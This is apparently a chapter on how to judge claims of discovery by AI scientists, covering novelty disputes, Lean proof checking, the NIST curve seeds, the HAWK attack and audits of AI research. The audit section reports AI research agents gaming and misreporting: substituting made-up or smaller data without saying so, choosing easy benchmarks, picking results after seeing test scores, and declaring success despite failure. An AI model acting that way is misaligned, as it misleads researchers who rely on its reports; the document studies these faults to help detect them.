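Much of the public argument was about the word "discovery". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic could reply that research on CRISPR also began when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA. The two sides agree about the evidence, since Anthropic says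 it doesn't know ART's function. Restating the claim as "agents noticed an undescribed array beside a known enzyme" resolves most of the disagreement.

No biologist had held that such arrays could not exist, so Anthropic's claim would not contradict expert consensus even if it is right. The case is therefore about whether the finding is new and what counts as a "discovery".

### Who knew about the repeats?

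Anthropic's claim to novelty was narrower than those in many headlines. The company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and said only that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports what he told the New York Times. He found the enzymes, which his team nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses known as jumbo phages. He said the team had studied them for four years without publishing and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems", though it is unclear from his remark whether they also knew about the repeats.

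Mestre's team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre asked whether Anthropic had used that information to train later models. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biologists cannot access them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and, according to Recul, says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

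Mestre has kept drafts of his dissertation in his Claude account. Dated drafts could show whether his team saw the repeats first, but not whether anything in them reached the model.

The public evidence on the second question somewhat favors Anthropic but doesn't settle it. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly, and that certain signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. Claude could therefore plausibly have spotted the array without having read about it. But a model that had picked up a hint in training might also have looked in the right place sooner, and the transcript might not show why. A useful test would be to give the same raw sequences to another company's model, which could not have trained on Mestre's chats. If that model flagged the same array, there would be no need to suppose a leak.

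Bot Mutiny addresses Mestre's suspicion about human direction by comparing Anthropic's documents. According to the company's post, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report adds a second phase, after the search, in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The claim that Claude noticed the array without help is therefore better supported than the claim that it did the study without help.

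The dispute doesn't weaken the evidence that the array exists, and if Mestre's team found it independently, that is further evidence for it. The dispute does affect who gets credit and how we judge Claude's ability, since recalling somebody's notes is a much smaller feat than noticing something it hadn't been told to look for.

### The Erdős problems

Anthropic's agents searched for earlier publications and found none. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. GPT-5 had only found existing publications on the problems Weil mentioned.

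Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no paper containing a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. If he had written that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open on Bloom's site, he would have been right. That would still have been a useful result, because old solutions can be very hard to find.

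AI systems have since solved some previously unsolved Erdős problems, but identifying which ones has taken care. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a valid, machine-checked proof of problem 124, but for an easier version than the one that mainly interested mathematicians. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281. A reader then pointed out that the result already followed from two old theorems, one of which Erdős himself had helped to prove in 1936. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument was different, so its proof was apparently still new.

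A Google DeepMind team reported a larger trial that January. It ran a system based on Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate answers and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős evidently meant. Five of those 13 solutions seemed new, and the other eight were for problems that already had published solutions. Checking the exact question therefore ruled out 50 of the technically correct answers, while the literature search ruled out eight. The team also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone realizing it. Mestre has a similar worry about ART, although his notes were never public.

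Later in 2026, AI systems moved on to much harder problems, including the ten that an internal OpenAI model solved. A famous problem is far less likely to have a forgotten solution, because many specialists have searched for one and would have recognized it. Obscure problems need the most thorough searches, since they may be open only because nobody has looked.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for earlier papers can show that a finding isn't new, but it can't prove that it is. If half of an AI scientist's apparently new findings are already in print, and a search turns up the earlier paper 80% of the time, a finding still has a one-in-six chance of being in print after a search finds nothing. That figure leaves out unpublished work like Mestre's, which a search of publications can't find.

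Automated searches also depend heavily on wording. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested Sakana AI's AI Scientist in 2025, they found that its simple keyword searches led the system to label established ideas as new, including micro-batching, a familiar way of training a model on small portions of data. A search can also miss earlier work that uses a different name. If Mestre had published a paper on "jumbotrons", a search for "array-associated reverse transcriptases" might well have missed it. Searching by content rather than by name is safer. In biology, this means comparing the DNA sequence with those in databases. In mathematics, it can mean working out a simple special case of the theorem and searching for that.

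Experts miss earlier work too, but they find more of it when they look for it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts tried to trace the sources of the ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. They concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly on the same task because the documents copied methods rather than sentences. A judge who consults a specialist should therefore ask where the idea might have come from, rather than whether it looks new.

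Specialists are also the best route to unpublished work. Shipman's remark suggests that a few emails to people who study these enzymes might have turned up Mestre's project before the announcement. Theses, conference talks, patents and grant summaries are worth checking too. Asking around reveals the finding to possible rivals, but researchers can protect themselves by posting a dated summary first.

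For a finding that contradicts consensus, the search for earlier work should include failed attempts. Somebody may have reported the same effect years ago and then traced it to a faulty instrument. A search limited to earlier claims of success will miss the paper that explains why the claim is wrong.

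## Findings that can be verified directly

Some findings are cheap to check no matter who or what produced them. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found four that do:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone with a calculator could confirm within minutes that Euler was wrong, without knowing how the search worked or whether Lander and Parkin were good mathematicians.

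A recipe that reproduces a published number and a proof that a computer can read are just as easy to test. Passing such a check can outweigh very low prior odds. Failing is less conclusive, because finding an error in a proposed counterexample doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

In July 2026, an AI system helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches a small area, is 1 everywhere, and a second rule, (x, y − x²), undoes it. The conjecture held that polynomials can undo any such rule whose determinant is a constant other than zero. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 produced a counterexample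 216 characters long. A reader can check such a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a constant other than zero and that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the rule impossible to undo.

### How a proof checker works

Most theorems have no test that short, but a computer can check a proof of any length if somebody writes it in Lean. The author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules of logic.

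A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. To prove the theorem, the author takes two even numbers, r + r and s + s, and gives r + s as the k for their sum. The kernel checks that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), using facts of arithmetic that it has already checked. If the author had given r + s + 1 instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, no matter how persuasive the accompanying paper was.

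An AI scientist can find a formal proof by any method, including guesswork, because readers rely only on the kernel, the small program that checks each step of the proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is short enough for people to inspect, and they can run other checkers on the same proof.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the headline claim. The machine-checked proof of Erdős problem 124, for example, settled only an easier version of the problem. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion about whole numbers that are both even and odd, because no such numbers exist. Other mismatches are harder to notice. Among Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects.

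A reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could add the claim that needed proving as an axiom. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows within seconds whether any step is missing. Most Lean proofs need no more than three standard axioms. Checking definitions takes longer, though it is easier when they come from Mathlib, a large library that many mathematicians share. For a proof of 100,000 lines, a reader may have to check only a few pages of statements and definitions, but someone who knows the field should read those pages carefully.

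This reading can fall behind when many results arrive together. In October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems at once. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." So before believing a result from such a collection, a judge should check whether it has a Lean proof at all.

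A Lean proof may also cover only part of an announcement. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, which makes calculus possible on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checker accepted a proof that one exception exists, while the papers claim infinitely many. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture, but people still have to read the papers to check the claim that there are infinitely many.

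### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. A cube has six flat sides, or facets, and a diameter of 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3.

In *The Hirsch conjecture*, Santos recalls announcing a counterexample in May 2010. It exceeded Hirsch's limit by only a few percent, so mathematicians turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. This conjecture states that some fixed polynomial in d and n is at least as large as the diameter of every polytope with d dimensions and n facets. The polynomial could be n² or n¹⁰⁰, as long as the same one works for every polytope.

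On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture that some polynomial bounds the diameter of every polytope. No such polynomial exists even if each step on a path between vertices may cross a low-dimensional face instead of following a single edge.

The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some experts had thought the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true, others had thought it false, and most would not have bet either way. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai organized a public online collaboration that failed to prove or disprove it (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Related results had given some support to those who thought it true. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026), for example, proved a version in which a path may also cut through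 the inside of the shape in certain directions. The disproof therefore ended a long disagreement rather than overturning a consensus. Someone who had thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false would have needed far less evidence than a machine-checked proof to accept the result.

*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean proof covers the disproof and the main bounds. Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean certificate, although she had not read the argument when she wrote about it. That is reasonable here because the conjecture takes only a few standard definitions to state, and a specialist could compare them with the formal version fairly quickly.

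One counterexample to the original Hirsch conjecture is a polytope small enough for a computer to examine directly. In *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) did this in the proof checker Coq, using a verified program to compute the polytope's corners and edges and then its diameter. Nobody could do the same for OpenAI's polytopes. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest as 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a number with about ten billion billion digits. That polytope also refutes a general claim, but it can be checked easily only because there is a proof about it in Lean, another proof checker.

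Lean can't be used to check whether the result is important. The conjecture mattered because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems such as scheduling deliveries. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof shows that this form can't always be fast. But Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited, because working versions of the method use tricks that the textbook form leaves out. One is to change the limits of the problem slightly before solving it, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with this change are fast.

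### The seeds behind the elliptic curves

Calculation can also settle a historical question if the events left an exact enough record. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for cryptography, which now secure much of the web. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that each curve has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number. A badly chosen b could in principle weaken the encryption. Each b came from scrambling a 20-byte number, called a seed, with a standard function. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Because the agency had planted a backdoor in a different standard, some people suspected there was one here too.

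The accepted story was more innocent. Jerry Solinas, who produced the seeds at the agency, said in 2014 that he had made them by scrambling a humorous English sentence whose wording he had forgotten. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier repeats a version in which the sentence was something like "Give Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a prize for finding the sentence. A speaker in *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (2023), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, looked forward to "the point where we find an intelligible English string".

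The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock, and not from any such string. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It’s just timestamps". Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the theory about a sentence, and that Claude solved it in under half an hour.

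In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he confirmed this with his own program. It starts drand48 with a time, written as the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970, and takes each 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed. If a candidate doesn't give a valid curve, the program tries the next 20 bytes. When he started it with 1:52:34 a.m. UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Other times in 1997 and 1998 gave the seeds of the other four curves in the same family.

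A match like this is practically impossible by luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If someone tried 10,000 candidates for each second, the chance that any would equal a particular 20-byte seed is less than one in 10³⁶. Anyone can run the recipe and compare the output with a document from 2000, so it doesn't matter that a language model proposed the recipe or that Anthropic had an interest in announcing it. The story it replaced relied on one man's memory, 17 years later, of a sentence that nobody could find.

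The match doesn't by itself rule out a backdoor, since the agency could have tried many different clock times until it got a curve it liked. Valsorda therefore worked out how many seeds this would have given it to choose from. If the agency could pick any second in two years (about 2²⁶ of them) and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had about 2³⁰ seeds. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weakness, but it would have required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds, roughly a trillion times as many.

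Some of the history remains unexplained. About half the suitable seeds the recipe generates never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good reason why. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that nobody yet knows the origin of one seed in another family of curves, or of most of the base points (the points where calculations on the curves begin).

### The weakness in HAWK

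HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model found it in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

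According to DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had a month to check it. That is still short compared with two years of review, because the claim could be tested directly. Someone who says they can recover a secret key can use it to sign a message, and the official software will either accept or reject the signature. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code Anthropic released ends with this test.

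The test works only on HAWK's smallest version. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes that this was a weakened version provided as a challenge, and that the attack would still take far too long against the sizes meant for real use. Mathematical analysis shows that HAWK is also weaker than expected at those sizes, but somebody has to read the analysis to check it. The designers could have made up for the loss of strength with longer keys, but these would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

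The attack contradicted experts less sharply than the two years of review suggest. Reviewers had looked for a serious weakness in HAWK and found none, which is weaker evidence than a proof of security, and nobody had such a proof. Anthropic itself calls the discovery an expected result, since the competition exists to expose such flaws, and notes that researchers broke an earlier candidate in an hour on a laptop. Green notes that the attack used tools specialists already had in a new way and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

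Anthropic published another result on the same day that was much harder to check. Claude had found a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Nobody can run this attack, because it would require encrypting an impossibly large number of chosen messages. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Each discovery cost about $100,000, but with HAWK the researchers could watch the attack succeed. Someone who wants others to believe a surprising attack on a cipher should therefore try to demonstrate it on a version small enough to break.

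### When people have to check a proof by reading it

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, such as 5 + 27 = 32. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32. The conjecture implies that this product is rarely much smaller than c. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many such sums.

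In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, containing what he said was a proof of the abc conjecture. The papers used a theory he had developed largely alone over many years, and few people could follow it. In March 2018 two mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, did not follow from what came before, and that no small change would repair it. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when he kept them separate.

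A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds. Some of the best people in the field had read the papers over thirteen years and still disagreed about one step, and at the end of 2025 most number theorists outside his circle did not accept the proof.

In 2025 Mochizuki expressed interest in putting the argument into Lean. A complete version with a correct statement and no extra axioms would show that abc is true, even to people who find his theory incomprehensible. If the translators got stuck at Corollary 3.12, critics would take this as confirmation of their objection, while supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory. Getting stuck would not show that the conjecture is false, but it would be clear that supporters had to write the step in a form that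 Lean's kernel accepts.

Mathematicians spent years studying Mochizuki's long, unfamiliar proof partly because of his earlier work. An AI scientist could produce a proof like that every day, and mathematicians can't give thousands of manuscripts the same attention. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a Lean version before reading a long proof by an AI scientist. The system that wrote the proof can often translate it into Lean.

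A proof that many people have read and everyone accepts can also contain mistakes. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers. Mathematicians classified them in a proof of about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles. They announced in the early 1980s that the work was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with over 1,000 more pages.

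The theorem held despite that gap. So an AI system that reports a mistake in a famous proof may well be right without having shown that the theorem is false. Anyone judging such a report should ask whether the faulty step can be repaired before concluding that experts were wrong about the theorem.

### Why most empirical findings need other checks

A few empirical claims are nearly as easy to check as a counterexample, because they are about the existence of a particular thing and people know where to find it. Biologists believed that coelacanths, a group of large fish, had died out with the dinosaurs, until a trawler caught one off South Africa in 1938. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night they looked.

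A specimen still requires more trust than an equation, because a fish or fossil can be faked, whereas Lander and Parkin's sum is correct however they obtained it. In 1912 British scientists presented the skull of a supposed human ancestor from Piltdown in Sussex. It took until 1953 to establish that somebody had combined a human skull with an ape's jaw.

Most empirical findings concern averages, causes or mechanisms, which no single case can settle. Their evidence is also too imprecise for the sort of match that identified the seeds, where the recipe had to reproduce 20 bytes exactly and only the right answer was likely to do that. A measured difference between two groups of patients has a margin of error, and several rival explanations usually fit within it.

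Lean can check the mathematics in an empirical paper, but it takes the paper's assumptions as given. In the invented study of hay fever tablets, a machine-checked proof could confirm that the statistical formula gives the right margin of error for patients who are comparable at the start. But the long-term users had by definition survived five years, so they weren't comparable with the rest. The proof would be valid even though the tablet does nothing. To find a mistake like that, somebody has to examine how the AI scientist chose the patients and what it did with the data.

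## Auditing the analysis behind the finding

An audit checks whether an AI scientist's data and code support the claim in its paper. The auditor obtains the work record, looks for known faults, reruns the code, compares the result with a null model, varies the analytic choices, and tests the claim under other conditions where it should also hold. The cheaper steps come first, and the auditor can stop if the claim clearly fails one. An audit usually costs much less than a new experiment because it mostly uses existing data.

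### Obtaining the work record

The work record shows whether an agent ran a single analysis or kept the best of 20, which a reader can't tell from the paper. Mo wants software to save the record automatically because nobody can document 10,000 overnight trials the next morning. The record should include the code, data, discarded attempts, prompts, outputs, random seeds, software library versions, and the model's exact version and settings. It should also link every conclusion to its analysis and every analysis to its data, so that if someone later corrects the data, the software can flag everything that depends on them.

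According to Mitchener and colleagues, every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a notebook containing code and its output. Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten tasks. Some agents analyze the dataset while others search the literature, and Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared store called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. When it determines that it has met its objective, it writes three or four reports.

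An average Kosmos run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, far more than an auditor can read. But the auditor can start from the sentence that states the surprising finding and follow its citation to a single notebook. The auditor can then look for other notebooks on the same question, since Kosmos may have cited the one analysis that worked.

Mo acknowledges that opening the record to inspection means paying for storage, giving researchers extra work, and risking privacy when the data are sensitive. Companies may also want to keep their prompts secret. A confidential audit would address some of these objections. Much of the technology already exists, since engineers track their experiments with programs such as MLflow. But Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

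The case for open records is weakest in mathematics, where a proof is enough by itself. Mo cites a Google DeepMind project in which neural networks found patterns in knot theory and mathematicians then proved theorems about them. An analysis of medical records has no equivalent of a proof, so readers need to see how the system got from the data to the conclusion.

Even a detailed record can mislead, because an operator could run a system ten times and hand over only the log of the best run. This is a good reason for someone other than the operator to store the logs as the system writes them. The commands the system ran and the output it received are better evidence than its own account of the work.

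### Four faults that a manuscript can hide

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of four faults that can remain largely hidden in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana's original system. They invented a task in which a program had to learn the rule that assigned labels to strings of colored shapes. Researchers normally divide the data for such a task into three parts. They train the program on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the final version works.

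Favorable benchmark choice means testing a method on the datasets most likely to make it look good. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest level when the instructions left out the best previous scores, and 47% when the instructions included them. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but about 80% of the time it took the first four on the list.

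Data leakage happens when information about the test data reaches the program before the final test. To detect it, Luo and colleagues randomly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so that a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage of the kind they were looking for, but four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores of 97% or more. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this. An auditor can use the same check on other systems, since a score above the limit means something went wrong.

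Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success gives the best result. Luo and colleagues gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two equally sensible scoring formulas and corrupted the labels so that the formulas would disagree. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering formula. Agent Laboratory was influenced by the order of the formulas, reporting only the shape-based one in all 20 runs where it was listed first and usually reporting both when it was listed second. The AI Scientist v2 often used a measure of its own instead.

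Selecting results afterwards means running many experiments and reporting the one that did best on the test data. Its score is partly luck and will probably fall on new data. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. This change should not have affected a system's choice. But The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing that experiment to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%.

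Luo and colleagues then asked a language model which of a set of research projects contained a particular fault. Half of them did, in some cases because the team had planted it. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. If it missed faults as often as it raised false alarms, its approval of a project had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 with the manuscript alone and 4.4 with the logs and code as well.

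A judge who has only the manuscript should therefore give little weight to a reviewer's failure to find these faults. Even with the record, an automated auditor's warning is only a reason to look more closely, because if one project in five had a fault, nearly half of the projects the auditor flagged would be sound. The auditor may also do worse on real projects, since in the test it knew which fault to look for, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

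Some faults are much cruder. In Beel and colleagues' test of Sakana's first AI Scientist, as summarized by Liu and colleagues, five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven completed papers contained wrong or invented numbers. That system is now old, and its error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports similar trouble with a newer set of agents, which failed on three of four research ideas. Recurring faults included drifting from the planned method when it proved difficult and declaring success despite obvious failure.

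### Rerunning the analysis

*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines a fabrication in AI research as a mismatch between the method in the paper and the method in the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. An auditor can run the code to find invented numbers and read it to check whether the agent used a simpler method than the one it described.

Running the same code again repeats any bugs in it. A more demanding test is to give a second analyst the data and the claim but not the code. Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports this way. The experts had to find their own support for each statement, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They confirmed 79.4% overall, but the rate varied by type of statement.

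| Type of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A surprising conclusion often needs one statement of each of the three types. In the study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos reached its conclusion about nucleotide recycling by combining its measurements with published evidence that recycling saves energy. If errors in the three types of statement were independent, all three statements would be right in about 41% of such conclusions (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579).

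The errors probably aren't independent, since a mistaken analysis makes a mistaken synthesis more likely. All three statements would be right 58% of the time if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 25% of the time if they never overlapped. The synthesis estimate comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Kosmos's developers chose the three reports, and trivial statements count as much as important ones in these figures.

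Reproducing a result almost exactly can still leave its interpretation open. For the 15 substances that changed most in the mouse brains, Kosmos's estimates of the change were nearly identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. This is good evidence that Kosmos calculated them correctly, but both analyses used the same data, which could not settle whether the brain was recycling nucleotides.

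### When a result does not reproduce

A failed reproduction often has an innocent explanation. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced SEER-Repro, a collection of 20 published studies based on SEER, a large US cancer registry, with their findings divided into 2,190 claims. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol read each paper, wrote its own code and tried to obtain the same results. For numerical claims, it had to come within 5% of the published figure.

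The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims and came close on another 3.5%. The rate ranged from 53% for a study of cervical cancer to over 99% for one of bone cancer. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues then looked for the causes of the 420 failures.

| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 |
| The agent's own errors | 48 |
| Method not fully described | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
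| No cause identified | 26 |
| Suspected errors in grading | 20 |

Most of the problems came from the data. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, so researchers using current releases can't recover exactly the same patients as some older studies. No category covers mistakes in the original papers. There could be such mistakes among the 26 unexplained failures or the 47 incomplete descriptions, but most failures gave no reason to doubt the published claim.

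An AI scientist can save the exact data, code and software versions as it works, which would have prevented most of these failures to reproduce. If its result doesn't reproduce from a complete record, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the work.

Even leading journals often publish incomplete descriptions of methods. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left out at least one choice needed to reach the reported number. An experienced astronomer might have known what to choose, but an agent or an outsider had to guess. An auditor who has the original code can look up the choice.

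An agent can usefully run the code, but a person should direct the audit and decide what a discrepancy means. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams assessing the reproducibility of quantitative social science. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

### Comparing the result with a null model

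Code can run correctly and still reproduce a pattern that arose by chance. A null model estimates how often chance would produce a pattern as strong as the reported one. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used null models to audit three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology.

One of Kosmos's hypotheses was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would show a stronger response afterwards from p53, a protein that helps cells respond to damaged DNA. For each of four cell lines (populations of cells grown in the laboratory), Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five genes Kosmos had named. They measured the p53 response by how much more active nine genes controlled by p53 became within six hours. The correlation was −0.40, which is weak and in the opposite direction to the prediction.

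They then built the null model by picking five genes at random, calculating the same average for each cell line, and correlating it with the same p53 response. They did this 10,000 times. In 75.6% of the trials, the random genes gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the one from Kosmos's genes. The empirical p-value is therefore 0.756, which means Kosmos's genes were no better at predicting the response than randomly chosen genes.

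Simple counting gives almost the same answer. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of them produce a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Two produce a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of about 0.08. Four cell lines could therefore never have provided convincing evidence for the hypothesis. The audit showed only that these data don't support the hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted, which is too strong if they mean that the genes have no effect on the response.

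Nusrat and Nusrat tested the other two hypotheses in a similar way. Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicted how strongly breast cancer cells responded to radiation. OGT was supposed to predict the response of a group of genes that radiation makes less active, and CDO1 the response of a group that it makes more active. Nusrat and Nusrat compared each of the two with 10,000 single genes picked at random. Kosmos also proposed a 12-gene signature to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment, and the researchers compared it with 5,000 random signatures of the same size.

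| Claim | Sample | Observed result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts the weakened response | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts the strengthened response | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Signature ranks patients by time to relapse | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
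| Signature has a large effect on relapse | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

The hypothesis about the two genes therefore had mixed results. OGT did no better than many random genes, but CDO1 was the strongest finding of the audit, with an empirical p-value of 0.0039. Nusrat and Nusrat call it well supported.

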